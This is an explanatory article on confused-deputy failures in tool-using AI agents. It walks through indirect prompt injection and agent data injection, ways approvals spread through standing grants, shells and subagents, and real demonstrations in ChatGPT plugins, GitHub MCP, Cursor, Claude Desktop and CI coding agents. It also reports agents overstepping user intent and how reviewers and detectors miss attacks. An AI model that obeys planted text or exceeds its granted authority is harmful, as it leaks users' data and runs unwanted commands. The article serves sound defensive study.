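# When an approved tool's output triggers an unapproved tool call: confused-deputy failures in LLM agents

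## What is a confused deputy, and how can an AI agent become one?

A confused deputy is a computer program that has some authority, such as the right to overwrite a file or send a payment, and is led by someone without that authority to use it for them. Operating-system designers described the problem in the 1980s, and it has come back with AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools (a mailbox search, a file editor, a refund service) and reading their results. It can become a confused deputy when a user approves one tool, that tool returns text containing a stranger's instruction, and the agent follows the instruction by calling a second tool that the user never approved.

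Whether harm follows depends on whether the model proposes the second call and whether the software around the model lets it run, two questions that are easy to confuse. The original confused deputy case, which involved no AI, shows that a permission check can work as designed and still allow the wrong action.

### Hardy's compiler

The problem gets its name from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). In it, Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a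 file in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a special right, the "home files license", to write to files in its own home directory.

The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in that directory too. One user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the license and opened it. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

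The compiler was allowed to write in SYSX, so checking its rights could not have helped. The user was not allowed to, but the operating system received the request from the compiler, and nothing in the request recorded whom the compiler was acting for. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler "serves two masters": it ran with authority from both the user who started it and the license, and it had no way to keep the two apart.

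Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write output to other directories, but people had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to anything in SYSX, but the programmers had written the output code before that directory name existed, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse to write to (SYSX)BILL specifically, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The output code had been correct until the compiler received the license. To discover the problem, an engineer would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

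The engineers then added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" by stating which of its two authorities it meant to use. A request to open the billing file on the user's authority would now fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some authority concerned things other than files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, they included fourteen ANDs and ORs.

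### Ambient authority and capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines the condition behind the accident, *ambient* authority, as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. When a Unix program opens a file, it passes along the file's name but no credential, so the request succeeds or fails based on what the program may do in general. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone judged worthy.

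Under ambient authority, the name of a resource and the right to use it come from separate sources. At Tymshare, the user supplied the name, the compiler's license supplied the right, and the operating system combined them. A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its use. In Hardy's design, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and for nothing else in SYSX. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass. No later step would have to work out whose authority applies, because the request would already contain it.

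Miller and colleagues caution that a program can still become a confused deputy if it holds several authorities and tries each one until one works. To avoid this, it has to keep each authority tied to the purpose for which it received it. On their account, the compiler used a right it properly held for the wrong purpose, and a purpose is much harder to write into a permission table than a file name.

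### The agent loop

An agent acts through a *harness*, the software around the model that carries out tool calls and contains the permission logic. Many harnesses use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of public MCP repositories that counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

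Take an agent at a shop's help desk that can read support tickets and issue refunds. One pass through its loop runs as follows:

1. A member of staff asks for a summary of the morning's tickets.
2. The model proposes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments; here, the ticket reader and a date.
3. A *gate* decides whether the call may run. The gate may be a fixed rule, a person who clicks "allow", or another model, and some calls meet no gate at all.
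4. The harness executes the call with the credentials it holds.
5. The *tool result*, in this case the text of the tickets, joins what the model reads next.
6. The model proposes another call, or it answers.

If a customer writes in a ticket that the agent should refund a certain account, that sentence arrives at step 5. If the model acts on it, it proposes the refund call at step 6, and the proposal goes to the gate like any other call.

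Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the loop as two equations:

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

(E_t, obs_t) = h(E_{t−1}, a_t)

In the upper line, the model f draws an action a_t given the user's prompt p, the history Tr of earlier actions and their results, and a memory M that persists between tasks. In the lower line, the action changes the outside world from state E_{t−1} to E_t and yields an observation obs_t, which for a tool call is the tool result. The equations omit a gate, which would come between the two lines. The observation then joins the history, so at the next step the stranger's sentence and the employee's request are both to the right of the bar, and either can change which action the model draws. The fact that the model draws a call does not determine whether the call is permitted. Surapani and colleagues advise designers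 to treat the model's output as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself.

### Indirect prompt injection

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022, when developers were joining their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt. They then trusted the output as though a firm boundary separated the two. Early work assumed that the attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) dropped that assumption and introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for attacks in which a third party places instructions in content that the model will read while it works for someone else. The attacker doesn't need access to the system, only to a web page, email or code repository that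 the system is likely to retrieve.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. If a user had let Bing's chat sidebar read a web page, text on that page could influence the sidebar, even if the text was invisible to a human reader. The most relevant result here is that retrieved text could control whether and how an application called its other APIs. Greshake and colleagues likened reading untrusted content to executing arbitrary code. Their demonstrations on early 2023 systems show that such attacks are possible but provide little evidence of how often they happen.

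Tool results can contain instructions that are not attacks, such as the steps in a recipe or in a set-up guide that the user has asked the agent to follow. Siu and colleagues therefore count an indirect injection only when both the agent follows an instruction from a source with no authority to give it and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. They give the example of a request to delete a file, which is routine cleaning in one context and destruction of data in another. The wording is identical in both cases, so a filter that looks only at the words has to get one of them wrong.

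### What carries over from the compiler, and what does not

Most of Hardy's parts have a counterpart in the agent.

| At Tymshare | In an agent |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The harness, acting on the model's proposals |
| The home files license | Credentials, and standing grants (approvals that cover future calls) |
| The file name the user typed | The instruction in the tool result |
| (SYSX)BILL | Whatever the second tool can change or disclose |
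| The check on the compiler's rights | A gate that asks only whether the agent may use the tool |

The Tymshare compiler became a confused deputy when somebody gave it a license, and an AI agent can become one in the same way, by gaining new permissions. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. Its code hasn't changed, but a calendar entry that could do little harm last month may now be able to trigger a payment.

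People disagree about which component is the confused deputy. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) places the model outside the trust boundary, the line past which data from a less trusted source should not direct a more trusted component. It treats the model as an untrusted parser and the runtime as the deputy, which becomes confused when it checks only that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form. David C locates the confusion in the model, which he calls "inherently confusable". Mellafe Zuvic's view is more useful for deciding what to repair. If a model proposes an unauthorized refund, the misuse of authority happens when the runtime executes the call, and the runtime is ordinary code that an engineer can change.

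David C's point shows where the analogy fails, though. The compiler followed fixed code that wrote to files in a finite number of places, each with a purpose its programmers knew, and with enough patience Hardy could have listed them. A model chooses its actions based on text, so no such list exists. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form is run as a database command. Developers prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the input as a command. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and it has no separate internal channel for commands. He concludes that designers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and the damage it causes.

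The outsider also contributes more than Hardy's user did. That user only chose where the compiler wrote debugging output it was going to write anyway. With one sentence in a support ticket, an outsider can supply the action, its target and a plausible reason for it.

Capabilities help with agents too, but they don't fully solve the problem. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* recommends them for Hardy's reason, that the right to act should be joined to the thing acted on. An agent with no capability for refunds cannot issue a refund, even if a ticket contains a request for one. But a help-desk agent that needs both tools will hold both capabilities, and a model driven by text will choose which to use, which is the situation Miller and colleagues warned about. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a proposal for capabilities bound to a purpose, includes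 a proof that if a destination is both authorized and visible to outsiders, no capability monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what passes can stop a leak through it. Such a monitor can detect only that a permitted call went to a permitted place. The proposal also claims that narrowing capabilities contains leaks to outside destinations that nobody authorized.

David C relays a simpler idea from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This is Hardy's hat-switching, except that the harness does the switching, so the harness has to track whose text the model is reading.

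### Three uses of the term

Writers on AI agents apply "confused deputy" to three different faults, and the repair for one can leave the others untouched.

An AI agent becomes a confused deputy when a third party's text leads it to use the user's authority in a way the user didn't intend. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, also treats the agent as a deputy that uses privileges on the user's behalf. *Delegation Without Trust* lists privilege escalation separately, for cases where injected text leads an agent to acquire new permissions or to call a tool outside its task. A second call that the user never approved can fall under either heading. If an existing standing grant covers the tool, the agent had the authority and the text led the agent to misuse it. If no grant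 covers the tool, the call can run only because an approval gate failed or was missing.

In other work, the term means that a user obtains something through the agent that the user may not access. Surapani and colleagues introduce the problem this way, as an intermediary acting with authority that the original requester may lack. In Siu and colleagues' model of permissions, for example, user A may open A's own calendar but not B's. If the agent's service account can open both, A can see B's calendar by asking the agent. No third party has planted any text, and asking A to approve the call would be pointless because A wants it to run. The harness has to check A's rights instead of its own. Strictly speaking, Hardy's story belongs here, because the compiler's own user typed (SYSX)BILL.

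The third fault is a login weakness in Model Context Protocol (MCP) proxy servers, which stand between many client programs and one outside service. MCP's *Security Best Practices* calls it a "confused deputy" problem. Such a proxy may present a single fixed identity to the service. Once a user has consented to that identity, the service leaves a cookie in the user's browser and stops asking. If the proxy also lets new clients register themselves and asks for no consent of its own, an attacker's client can use the earlier consent, which the user meant for a different client, to gain access to the service as that user. The guidance requires the proxy to record consent for each client separately and to check that record before it forwards anyone to the service's login. MCP deprecated this form of self-registration as of its 28 July 2026 protocol version, but proxies that still support it remain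 exposed. The flaw does not depend on a language model, and a proxy that has fixed it can still return a tool result containing a stranger's instructions.

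## How can approving one tool lead to a call the user never approved?

If an approved tool's output contains a stranger's instruction and the model responds with a second tool call, that call runs only if the harness allows it. The harness can allow it for several reasons, which an invented example lets us vary one at a time.

### One ticket, step by step

Priya works at the help desk of a shop that sells coffee machines. Her agent has a ticket reader and an email sender, and she has set the harness to ask her before either runs. The ticket reader returns a customer's message together with the shop's records of other customers who reported the same fault, because staff usually want both. A stranger submits a ticket that includes a request to email those records to an outside address.

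| Step | What the model can read | Permission state |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Priya asks for a summary of the ticket | Her request and the descriptions of both tools | Both tools need approval |
| 2. The model proposes reading the ticket, and Priya clicks "allow" | The same, plus the proposed call | Approval to read this ticket; email still needs approval |
| 3. The ticket reader returns its result | The same, plus the stranger's request and the customer records | Unchanged |
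| 4. The model proposes emailing the records | The same, plus the proposed email | Unchanged |
| 5. The gate finds no approval for email and prompts Priya, who refuses | The same, plus notice of the refusal | Unchanged; no email goes out |

Step 3 changes the model's context but not the permission state. The stranger's text can affect what the model proposes, but it can't add to Priya's approvals. As of October 2026, the documentation from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, draws the same distinction between instructions in a prompt, which shape what the model tries to do, and permission rules, which the harness enforces.

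Surapani and colleagues describe the table's two columns as two graphs. One records who passed authority to whom, and the other records where content came from and where it can flow. The ticket system belongs to both because the agent needs permission to use it and it supplies text that nobody has vetted. At step 2, Priya decided only whether the agent could use the ticket system.

In this version, the attack got the model to try to send customer records to an outside address, but it failed because the call needed Priya's approval. She had asked for a summary, so the request was easy to refuse.

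### Five ways the email can still go out

Each variation below changes the permission state or the way the harness applies it. The stranger's ticket stays the same.

Suppose the email tool has no gate. The model proposes the email and the harness sends it without asking Priya. Developers often leave gates off to save users from constant prompts, usually for calls that only read. Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only shell commands without a prompt in every mode, with a few exceptions. Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a 2025 post on a security blog, found that Claude's desktop app requested permission for tools that a user had added but not for Anthropic's own tools, such as search. Exempting reads makes sense if the agent can do nothing with what it reads, but it is riskier if the agent can also send messages. Surapani and colleagues point out that a policy may permit both reading a sensitive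 file and sending an email, which together can leak the file.

Suppose the gate is back, but last month Priya chose "don't ask again" when the agent emailed a repair manual to a customer. That choice saved a rule that lets the new email run without her approval. She had emails like the manual in mind, but the rule covers email in general. In Claude Code, a saved approval for a shell command applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository, while an approval to modify files lasts until the session ends. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. That helps users judge the scope of a rule, but they still can't foresee why an agent will use it later. Claude Code's settings files also can't restrict a rule for an MCP tool by the tool's arguments, so a settings rule that allows an MCP email tool allows every recipient.

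*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) represents a grant as a set of fields: the person who gave it, the agent, the session, the tool and the pattern of calls it covers. None of these fields records whose text led to a call, so a gate that only matches calls against such a grant will treat Priya's request and the stranger's the same way.

In another version, the shop never built a ticket reader. The agent reads tickets through a shell, a program that runs whatever command it receives, and Priya approved the shell for that purpose. But the shell can also send email, so the agent needs no second tool, and the harness receives another call to a tool Priya has already approved. Although no one wrote a careless rule about email, her approval is again too broad because it covers everything a shell can do, not just reading tickets.

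Anthropic's documentation warns that even if a user limits the agent's web-fetching tool to certain sites, the agent can still reach any address if the user has also allowed the shell. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a partial remedy. In auto mode, a model called the *automatic reviewer* replaces the user in approving or blocking tool calls that no earlier rule has settled. When a user turns this mode on, the harness drops saved rules that amount to permission to run any code, such as blanket shell access, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewer. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to drop will always be incomplete. A sandbox that restricts files and network connections doesn't need such a list, because its limits don't depend on how the agent words a command.

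Approvals can also spread through *subagents*, which the main agent starts to do part of a job. Suppose Priya allows email for one session because she and the main agent are writing to a supplier, and she is reading each draft. The main agent hands the ticket queue to a subagent, which inherits the email approval, reads the stranger's ticket and sends the records. Priya's consent is too broad because the harness extends it from the drafts she was reading to the subagent's work, which she wasn't watching.

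According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude Code's built-in subagents inherit the parent conversation's permission rules, although most have a restricted set of tools. Anthropic's developer documentation adds that subagents inherit the parent's mode if that mode skips permission checks, accepts edits automatically or leaves approvals to a model. If a user adds an allow rule so that a plugin's subagent can do its job, the rule also applies to the rest of the session.

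A subagent may also have authority that the user never gave the main agent. Surapani and colleagues describe a case where a user authorizes an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox, and one message contains a payment request. The main agent passes the request, but not the read-only limit, to a finance subagent. The payment service accepts the subagent's valid credential, although the user never consented to the payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* places the weakness in the receiving agent, which treats a request from another agent as already approved, and notes that the same thing can happen in processes without AI.

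The last possibility is that the gate works, the prompt reaches Priya, and she clicks "allow". Perhaps the model treated the stranger's request as genuine and described the email as a routine fault report to the manufacturer. Her consent is misinformed because she agreed to send the manufacturer a report, but the harness sent customer records to a stranger.

An automatic reviewer can make a similar mistake. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its reviewer had let through and found that, in most cases, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user said authorized the action. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a code change without saying that it could overwrite the project's history. In these cases the agents had gone too far in trying to help, without any attacker's text to mislead them or the reviewer.

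The right fix depends on what was wrong with the consent. If the user never gave it, a developer can add an approval prompt. If it was too broad, the user or developer can narrow the grant or replace the tool with one that does less. If it was based on false information, another prompt won't help, because it would show Priya the same false information.

### Two probabilities

A harness can run a call from the agent only if the model has proposed it. The chance that an unapproved call runs is therefore

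P(call runs) = P(model proposes it) × P(gate passes it, given that it was proposed)

The two terms on the right are the *proposal rate* and the *pass rate*. Both are rates per exposure, where an exposure is one time the agent reads the stranger's text. The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds for any model and any gate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model proposes the email in 5% of exposures and the gate passes 20% of those proposals. The chance that the email goes out is then 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1% per exposure. Over 50 independent exposures, the chance that it goes out at least once is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. A busy help desk can therefore face a serious risk even if the rate per ticket is low.

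The 39% depends on the exposures being independent. If all 50 tickets contain the same text, and that text either always works or never does, the chance of at least one success stays at 1%. If an attacker can see which attempts fail and rewrite the ticket each time, later attempts may succeed more often than the first, and 39% would be too low.

When a missing gate, a standing grant, an overly broad tool or an inherited approval lets the call through, the pass rate is 1 and the model's resistance is the only protection left. The chance of an unapproved call is then the full 5% per exposure, and the chance of at least one over 50 independent exposures is about 92%. Surapani and colleagues recommend training models to propose fewer unauthorized calls, but only as a first filter, because a trained model complies only with some probability and leaves no record of a policy decision.

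A developer can also reduce either term to zero. If the harness refuses every email, none is sent, however often the model proposes one. When a user denies a whole tool by name, Claude Code removes it from the model's context, so the model can't call it.

The equation also helps interpret test results. A test that executes every call the model proposes measures only the proposal rate. Its result matches the risk in a real product only if the product has no working gate.

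### When the gate reads the stranger's text

The pass rate covers only calls the model has already proposed, so a developer can't measure it by testing the gate on a general sample of bad calls. Text that gets the model to propose a bad call may also be unusually likely to get that call past the gate.

For example, suppose that 90% of malicious tickets are crude and 10% are plausible, and that plausible tickets are more likely to succeed against both the model and the gate. These figures are also invented, chosen so that the averages match the earlier example.

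| | Crude tickets | Plausible tickets | All tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious tickets | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Chance that the model proposes the email | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the gate would pass the email | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the email goes out | 0.003 | 0.208 | 0.0235 |

A developer who measured the model and the gate separately and multiplied the averages would again get 1%, but the true figure is 2.35%. Plausible tickets are only a tenth of all tickets but account for 64% of the emails the model proposes, so most of the emails the gate checks come from the tickets it handles worst. Its pass rate for proposed emails is therefore 0.47, not 0.20. Over 50 independent exposures, the chance that at least one email goes out is about 70%, not the 39% implied by the 1% estimate.

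If a person or model decides whether to allow a call after reading the ticket or the agent's account of it, a persuasive ticket can influence the decision. A fixed rule that checks only the tool and the recipient gives the same result however persuasive the ticket is.

Anthropic designed its automatic reviewer to limit this. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the tool results, which can contain a stranger's text, and the agent's own prose, which may repeat that text as a justification. In the example, the reviewer would receive Priya's request for a summary and a proposed call to email customer records to an outside address, and it could block the email without reading the ticket.

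Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer the tool results and the agent's prose, but it then did worse on a set of real actions in which agents had gone beyond what users wanted. When the reviewer received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The set had 52 actions, all examples of overeager behavior, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well each design resists injected instructions. The case for Anthropic's chosen design as a defense against injection rests mainly on keeping tool results and the agent's prose from the reviewer.

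Some of the stranger's influence still gets through, because the outside address in the proposed email came from the ticket and the subject line might have too. Delegating to a subagent can increase that influence. Inside the subagent, the main agent's instructions replace the user's message, so a task that began in the ticket can look like something Priya requested. Anthropic therefore runs the reviewer when the main agent hands over a task, while the reviewer can still recognize that the agent chose the task itself. It runs the reviewer again when the subagent returns its results, in case something the subagent read has misled it. If the reviewer finds a problem at that point, it only warns the main agent, and any email the subagent sent has already gone out.

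Auto mode also scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent. The scan is meant to lower the proposal rate, and the reviewer is meant to lower the pass rate. Anthropic argues that getting past both is much harder than getting past either one. That is most likely true if the two layers fail on different texts, because the second layer adds less than its average performance suggests when the same texts get past both.

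### False facts instead of orders

A stranger can also cause a wrong call without giving the agent any instructions. Suppose Priya tells the agent to email an order record to the customer at the address on file. The ticket system fills in that address field itself, but the stranger's message includes text that looks like the field and gives a different address. The model mistakes the imitation for the real field and proposes an email to the stranger. The tool and the task match Priya's request, and only the recipient is wrong.

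Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, named this kind of attack *agent data injection* in July 2026. They divide the data an agent reads into trusted data, D_T, which the tool or agent generates itself, and untrusted data, D_U, which outsiders can write. A sender's address is trusted data and the body of the email is untrusted. If I stands for the instructions from the user and developer, D_A for the attacker's text, and ‖ for adding one piece of text to another, an ordinary injected instruction works like this:

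LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

Agent data injection works like this:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The left sides are identical because the attacker writes in the same place each time, and the right sides show what the model mistakes the text for. An injected instruction works if the model responds as though the text were part of its instructions, while agent data injection works if the model responds as though the tool itself had supplied the text.

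Software normally uses exact rules to read the punctuation that separates fields. A language model infers the structure instead, so even an inexact imitation of that punctuation can mislead it. Choi and colleagues asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google questions about data that contained such imitations. The models returned the attacker's value in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases for data in JSON, a common format for tool results, and in 33.3% to 100% for web-page data. The tests measured only misreading, and no model called a tool.

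The team then demonstrated the attack on products. In Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser, a user asked for a summary of product reviews and the agent clicked a purchase button. In Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, a user asked the agent to apply a fix from a project's maintainer, and the agent ran a stranger's command. In the same three coding agents, a user asked for a review of a code change before merging it, and the agent merged malicious code it had never examined.

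Most of these agents asked for approval first. The prompt in Claude in Chrome showed that the agent wanted to click something, but not what or why. The coding agents showed their reasoning, but they had based it on the false facts, so a stranger's command looked like the maintainer's fix. The user was misinformed when consenting, as Priya was when she approved the supposed fault report, but here the action also matched what the user had asked for.

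Detectors built for injected instructions perform poorly against injected data, such as a false address or author name. Some detectors look for text that reads like an order, which false data doesn't. Others compare the agent's action with the user's request, and the action fits. Choi and colleagues tested both kinds on an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in email, banking and similar settings. Llama Prompt Guard 2, which scans incoming text, caught 326 of 935 injected instructions but none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck, which compares actions with the request, allowed 94 of the 108 and referred the other 14 to a person. It gave the right reason for only one of those 14, so a person reviewing the others would have looked for the wrong problem.

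With no added defense, 0.2% of the injected instructions and 49.1% of the data injections succeeded against the agent. The instructions came from an existing benchmark, while the team wrote the data injections for this study. Because this compares familiar attacks with new ones, it doesn't show that injected instructions are a solved problem. The team also counted some false final answers as successful attacks, so 49.1% is not the rate of wrong tool calls.

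Anthropic chose to hide tool results from its reviewer. It acknowledges that if a user never named an item, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a tool result or made it up. The same limit would apply to Priya's order record, because a reviewer that receives her request and the proposed email, but not the ticket system's data, can't check whether the address is the one on file.

Defenses that target the data did better. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the purchase-button attack because it labels the parts of a page with random identifiers that an attacker can't predict. In the AgentDojo tests, adding random labels to field names cut successful data injections from 49.1% to 28.7%. Strictly tracking where data came from stopped all of them, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

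OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the team's reports. In July 2026 Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that he knew of no released or planned fix, and the outlet said there was no public report of anyone using the technique in a real attack. Choi says in *Agent Data Injection*, a post on his laboratory's website, that the purchase-button attack still works on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

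## Where has this happened in real products?

Priya's shop is invented, but researchers have produced the same failure in products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and in the code editor Cursor. In the five cases below, which run from May 2023 to the summer of 2026, the researchers planted the hostile text themselves to show that an attack would work. We can learn from such demonstrations which gate failed, but not how often criminals try the same thing. The best evidence on that is Google's survey of public web pages, published in April 2026.

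### ChatGPT plugins, May 2023

In 2023, OpenAI let ChatGPT users install plugins that connected it to outside services. The security researcher Johann Rehberger first saw one plugin's output trigger another plugin when he tried one for the travel company Expedia. ChatGPT opened a web page, and text on the page led it to start a flight search that the user hadn't requested.

An unwanted flight search does little harm, so Rehberger looked for a plugin with more authority and chose Zapier's, which could read a user's email once the user had connected the account. In *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on his blog Embrace The Red, he describes a user opening a web page through WebPilot, a browsing plugin. Text on the page leads ChatGPT to fetch the user's latest email through Zapier, summarize it, and call WebPilot again to send the summary to the attacker. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and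 have your email stolen*, Willison (2023) called this the first working attack he had seen that took private data through ChatGPT plugins.

The user had enabled both plugins and given Zapier access to the mailbox, but had asked only for a web page. ChatGPT had no gate between one plugin's output and the next plugin's call. A gate that checked only tool names could have stopped the attack only at the Zapier call, because the call that leaked the summary went to the browsing plugin the user had chosen.

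The Zapier call only read data, and developers often exempt such calls from approval. Rehberger compares the attack to cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site in the visitor's name. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, he points out that reads pose a danger with plugins that they don't pose in the browser attack, because ChatGPT can pass on what it reads in several ways.

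Zapier responded by requiring the user to confirm each action while logged in. Without the login requirement, injected text could have led ChatGPT to click through a confirmation link in the chat. OpenAI removed a different vulnerable plugin from its store. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* records that OpenAI also published guidance for plugin developers on user confirmation. Rehberger had wanted ChatGPT itself to stop plugins from calling one another by default. Because it didn't, each plugin's developer had to add their own safeguard.

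### The GitHub MCP server, May 2025

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offers an MCP server that lets an agent work in a user's account. A user may have public repositories, where any outsider can report a problem by opening an issue, and private ones that only the user can read. The agent can often access both.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates a confused-deputy failure in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, running Claude 4 Opus. The researchers set up an account with public and private repositories, planted instructions in an issue on the public one, and asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue and then the private repositories, and copied what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the user's private projects, the user's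 salary and a plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each call by default, so a user who read the prompts could have refused. Invariant Labs assumed the user had chosen "Always Allow" and stopped watching, which it said many people do, although it gave no figures. The agent's access was also too broad, because the user wanted it to read issues in one repository but its credentials opened all of the user's repositories.

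Invariant Labs did not consider this a bug in GitHub's server, which did what an authorized agent asked, and concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. It recommended a rule in the harness that limits the agent to one repository per session. The rule compares each call's arguments with those of earlier calls, so it would have blocked the first read of a private repository however persuasive the issue was. It would also block a developer whose task spans two repositories. The company sells software that enforces such rules, so it had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning holds regardless.

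The researchers also say that fairly simple instructions were enough for the demonstration to work on Claude 4 Opus, which was new at the time. They published one successful run rather than a success rate, so the proposal rate is unknown.

### Cursor and a Slack message, August 2025

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. According to SC Media, a user who connects it to the workplace chat service Slack can ask for a summary of recent messages. If one of those messages comes from a public channel, a stranger may have written it.

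In *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, Abu (2025) reports that such a message could lead the agent to edit the file in which Cursor lists its MCP servers. Cursor started any new server in the list immediately and without confirmation, and starting a server means running a command on the user's computer. An agent with permission to edit that file could therefore run any program.

Cursor had an approval step, and there are two accounts of why it failed. According to Abu, Cursor wrote the agent's suggested edit to disk before the user had accepted or rejected it, so the command ran even if the user clicked "reject". MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, reports that Cursor asked for approval before the agent edited an existing configuration file of this type, but not before it created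 a new one. Either fault lets the command run without the user's approval.

Aim Labs, the research group where Abu worked, reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a fix the next day. Abu says version 1.3 fixed the flaw, but MITRE lists every version before 1.3.9 as affected, so the two sources disagree about whether the 1.3 releases before 1.3.9 were vulnerable.

### Claude Desktop and a calendar entry, February 2026

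Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that a user can install with one click. They run outside any sandbox, with the user's access to the computer. On 9 February 2026, the browser security company LayerX published a demonstration that used two connected tools, Google Calendar and Desktop Commander, which runs commands on the computer.

In LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, the user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to download and run some code, and Claude did so through Desktop Commander, a tool that runs commands. LayerX reported that no confirmation prompt appeared, and argued that there is no legitimate reason to pass calendar text to such a tool unless the user has knowingly agreed at least once.

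Anthropic declined to change the product. It told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", because users choose which local servers to install and what permissions to give them. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* also reports a spokesperson's statement that the attack works only on someone who has deliberately installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts.

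If Anthropic is right about the settings, LayerX saw no prompt because the user had already turned prompts off by granting standing permission. The previous May, Invariant Labs described Claude Desktop as asking for confirmation for each call by default, which supports Anthropic on this point. But that doesn't settle whether the product should let one grant cover commands that come from a stranger's calendar invitation. Roy Paz, LayerX's principal researcher on the case, wants vendors and users to agree on who is responsible for which layer of security.

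The vague request also complicates the case, because a person who tells an assistant to take care of their calendar events has, in a sense, asked it to act on what the events contain. Few people would mean for it to download and run code, but what they have authorized is less clear than when a user asks only for a summary. LayerX's own assessment gave the flaw 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale. Its figure of more than 10,000 users is the number of people with extensions installed, but the demonstrated attack requires both a tool that outsiders can write to and another that can run commands.

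### Coding agents in repository workflows, 2026

In the first four cases, a user was at the keyboard and might have noticed something. Many software projects also have workflows that automatically start an agent to sort or review each issue or proposed change from an outsider. The approval is the workflow's configuration, which a maintainer wrote earlier and which covers every later submission, so nobody sees an approval prompt.

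Elad Meged of Novee Security tested Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in the vendors' own repositories, with vendor-supplied configurations. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, text in an issue in Anthropic's repository led the agent to run commands, read files and disclose credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's own service.

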